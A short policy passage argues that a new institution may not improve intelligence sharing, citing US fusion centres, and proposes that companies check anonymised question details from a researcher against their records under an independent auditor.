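A new institution wouldn't necessarily make people cooperate. CNAS (2025) considers the present arrangements insufficient, with technical expertise concentrated in a few companies while the government tries to catch up. But the United States already has fusion centres, set up after the September 2001 attacks to share intelligence, and in 2012 a Senate subcommittee found that their reports were often poor and mostly unrelated to terrorism. Seth Jones of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told a congressional hearing in July that security organisations still weren't sharing information, according to AFCEA, an association for defence and intelligence professionals.

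A smaller arrangement could start sooner. With her interviewees' consent, a researcher could give each company a list of approximate dates, places and types of question, without names. The company would search its own records and say only whether it had found a match. An independent auditor would check the search, since otherwise nobody outside the company could confirm a report that it had found nothing.
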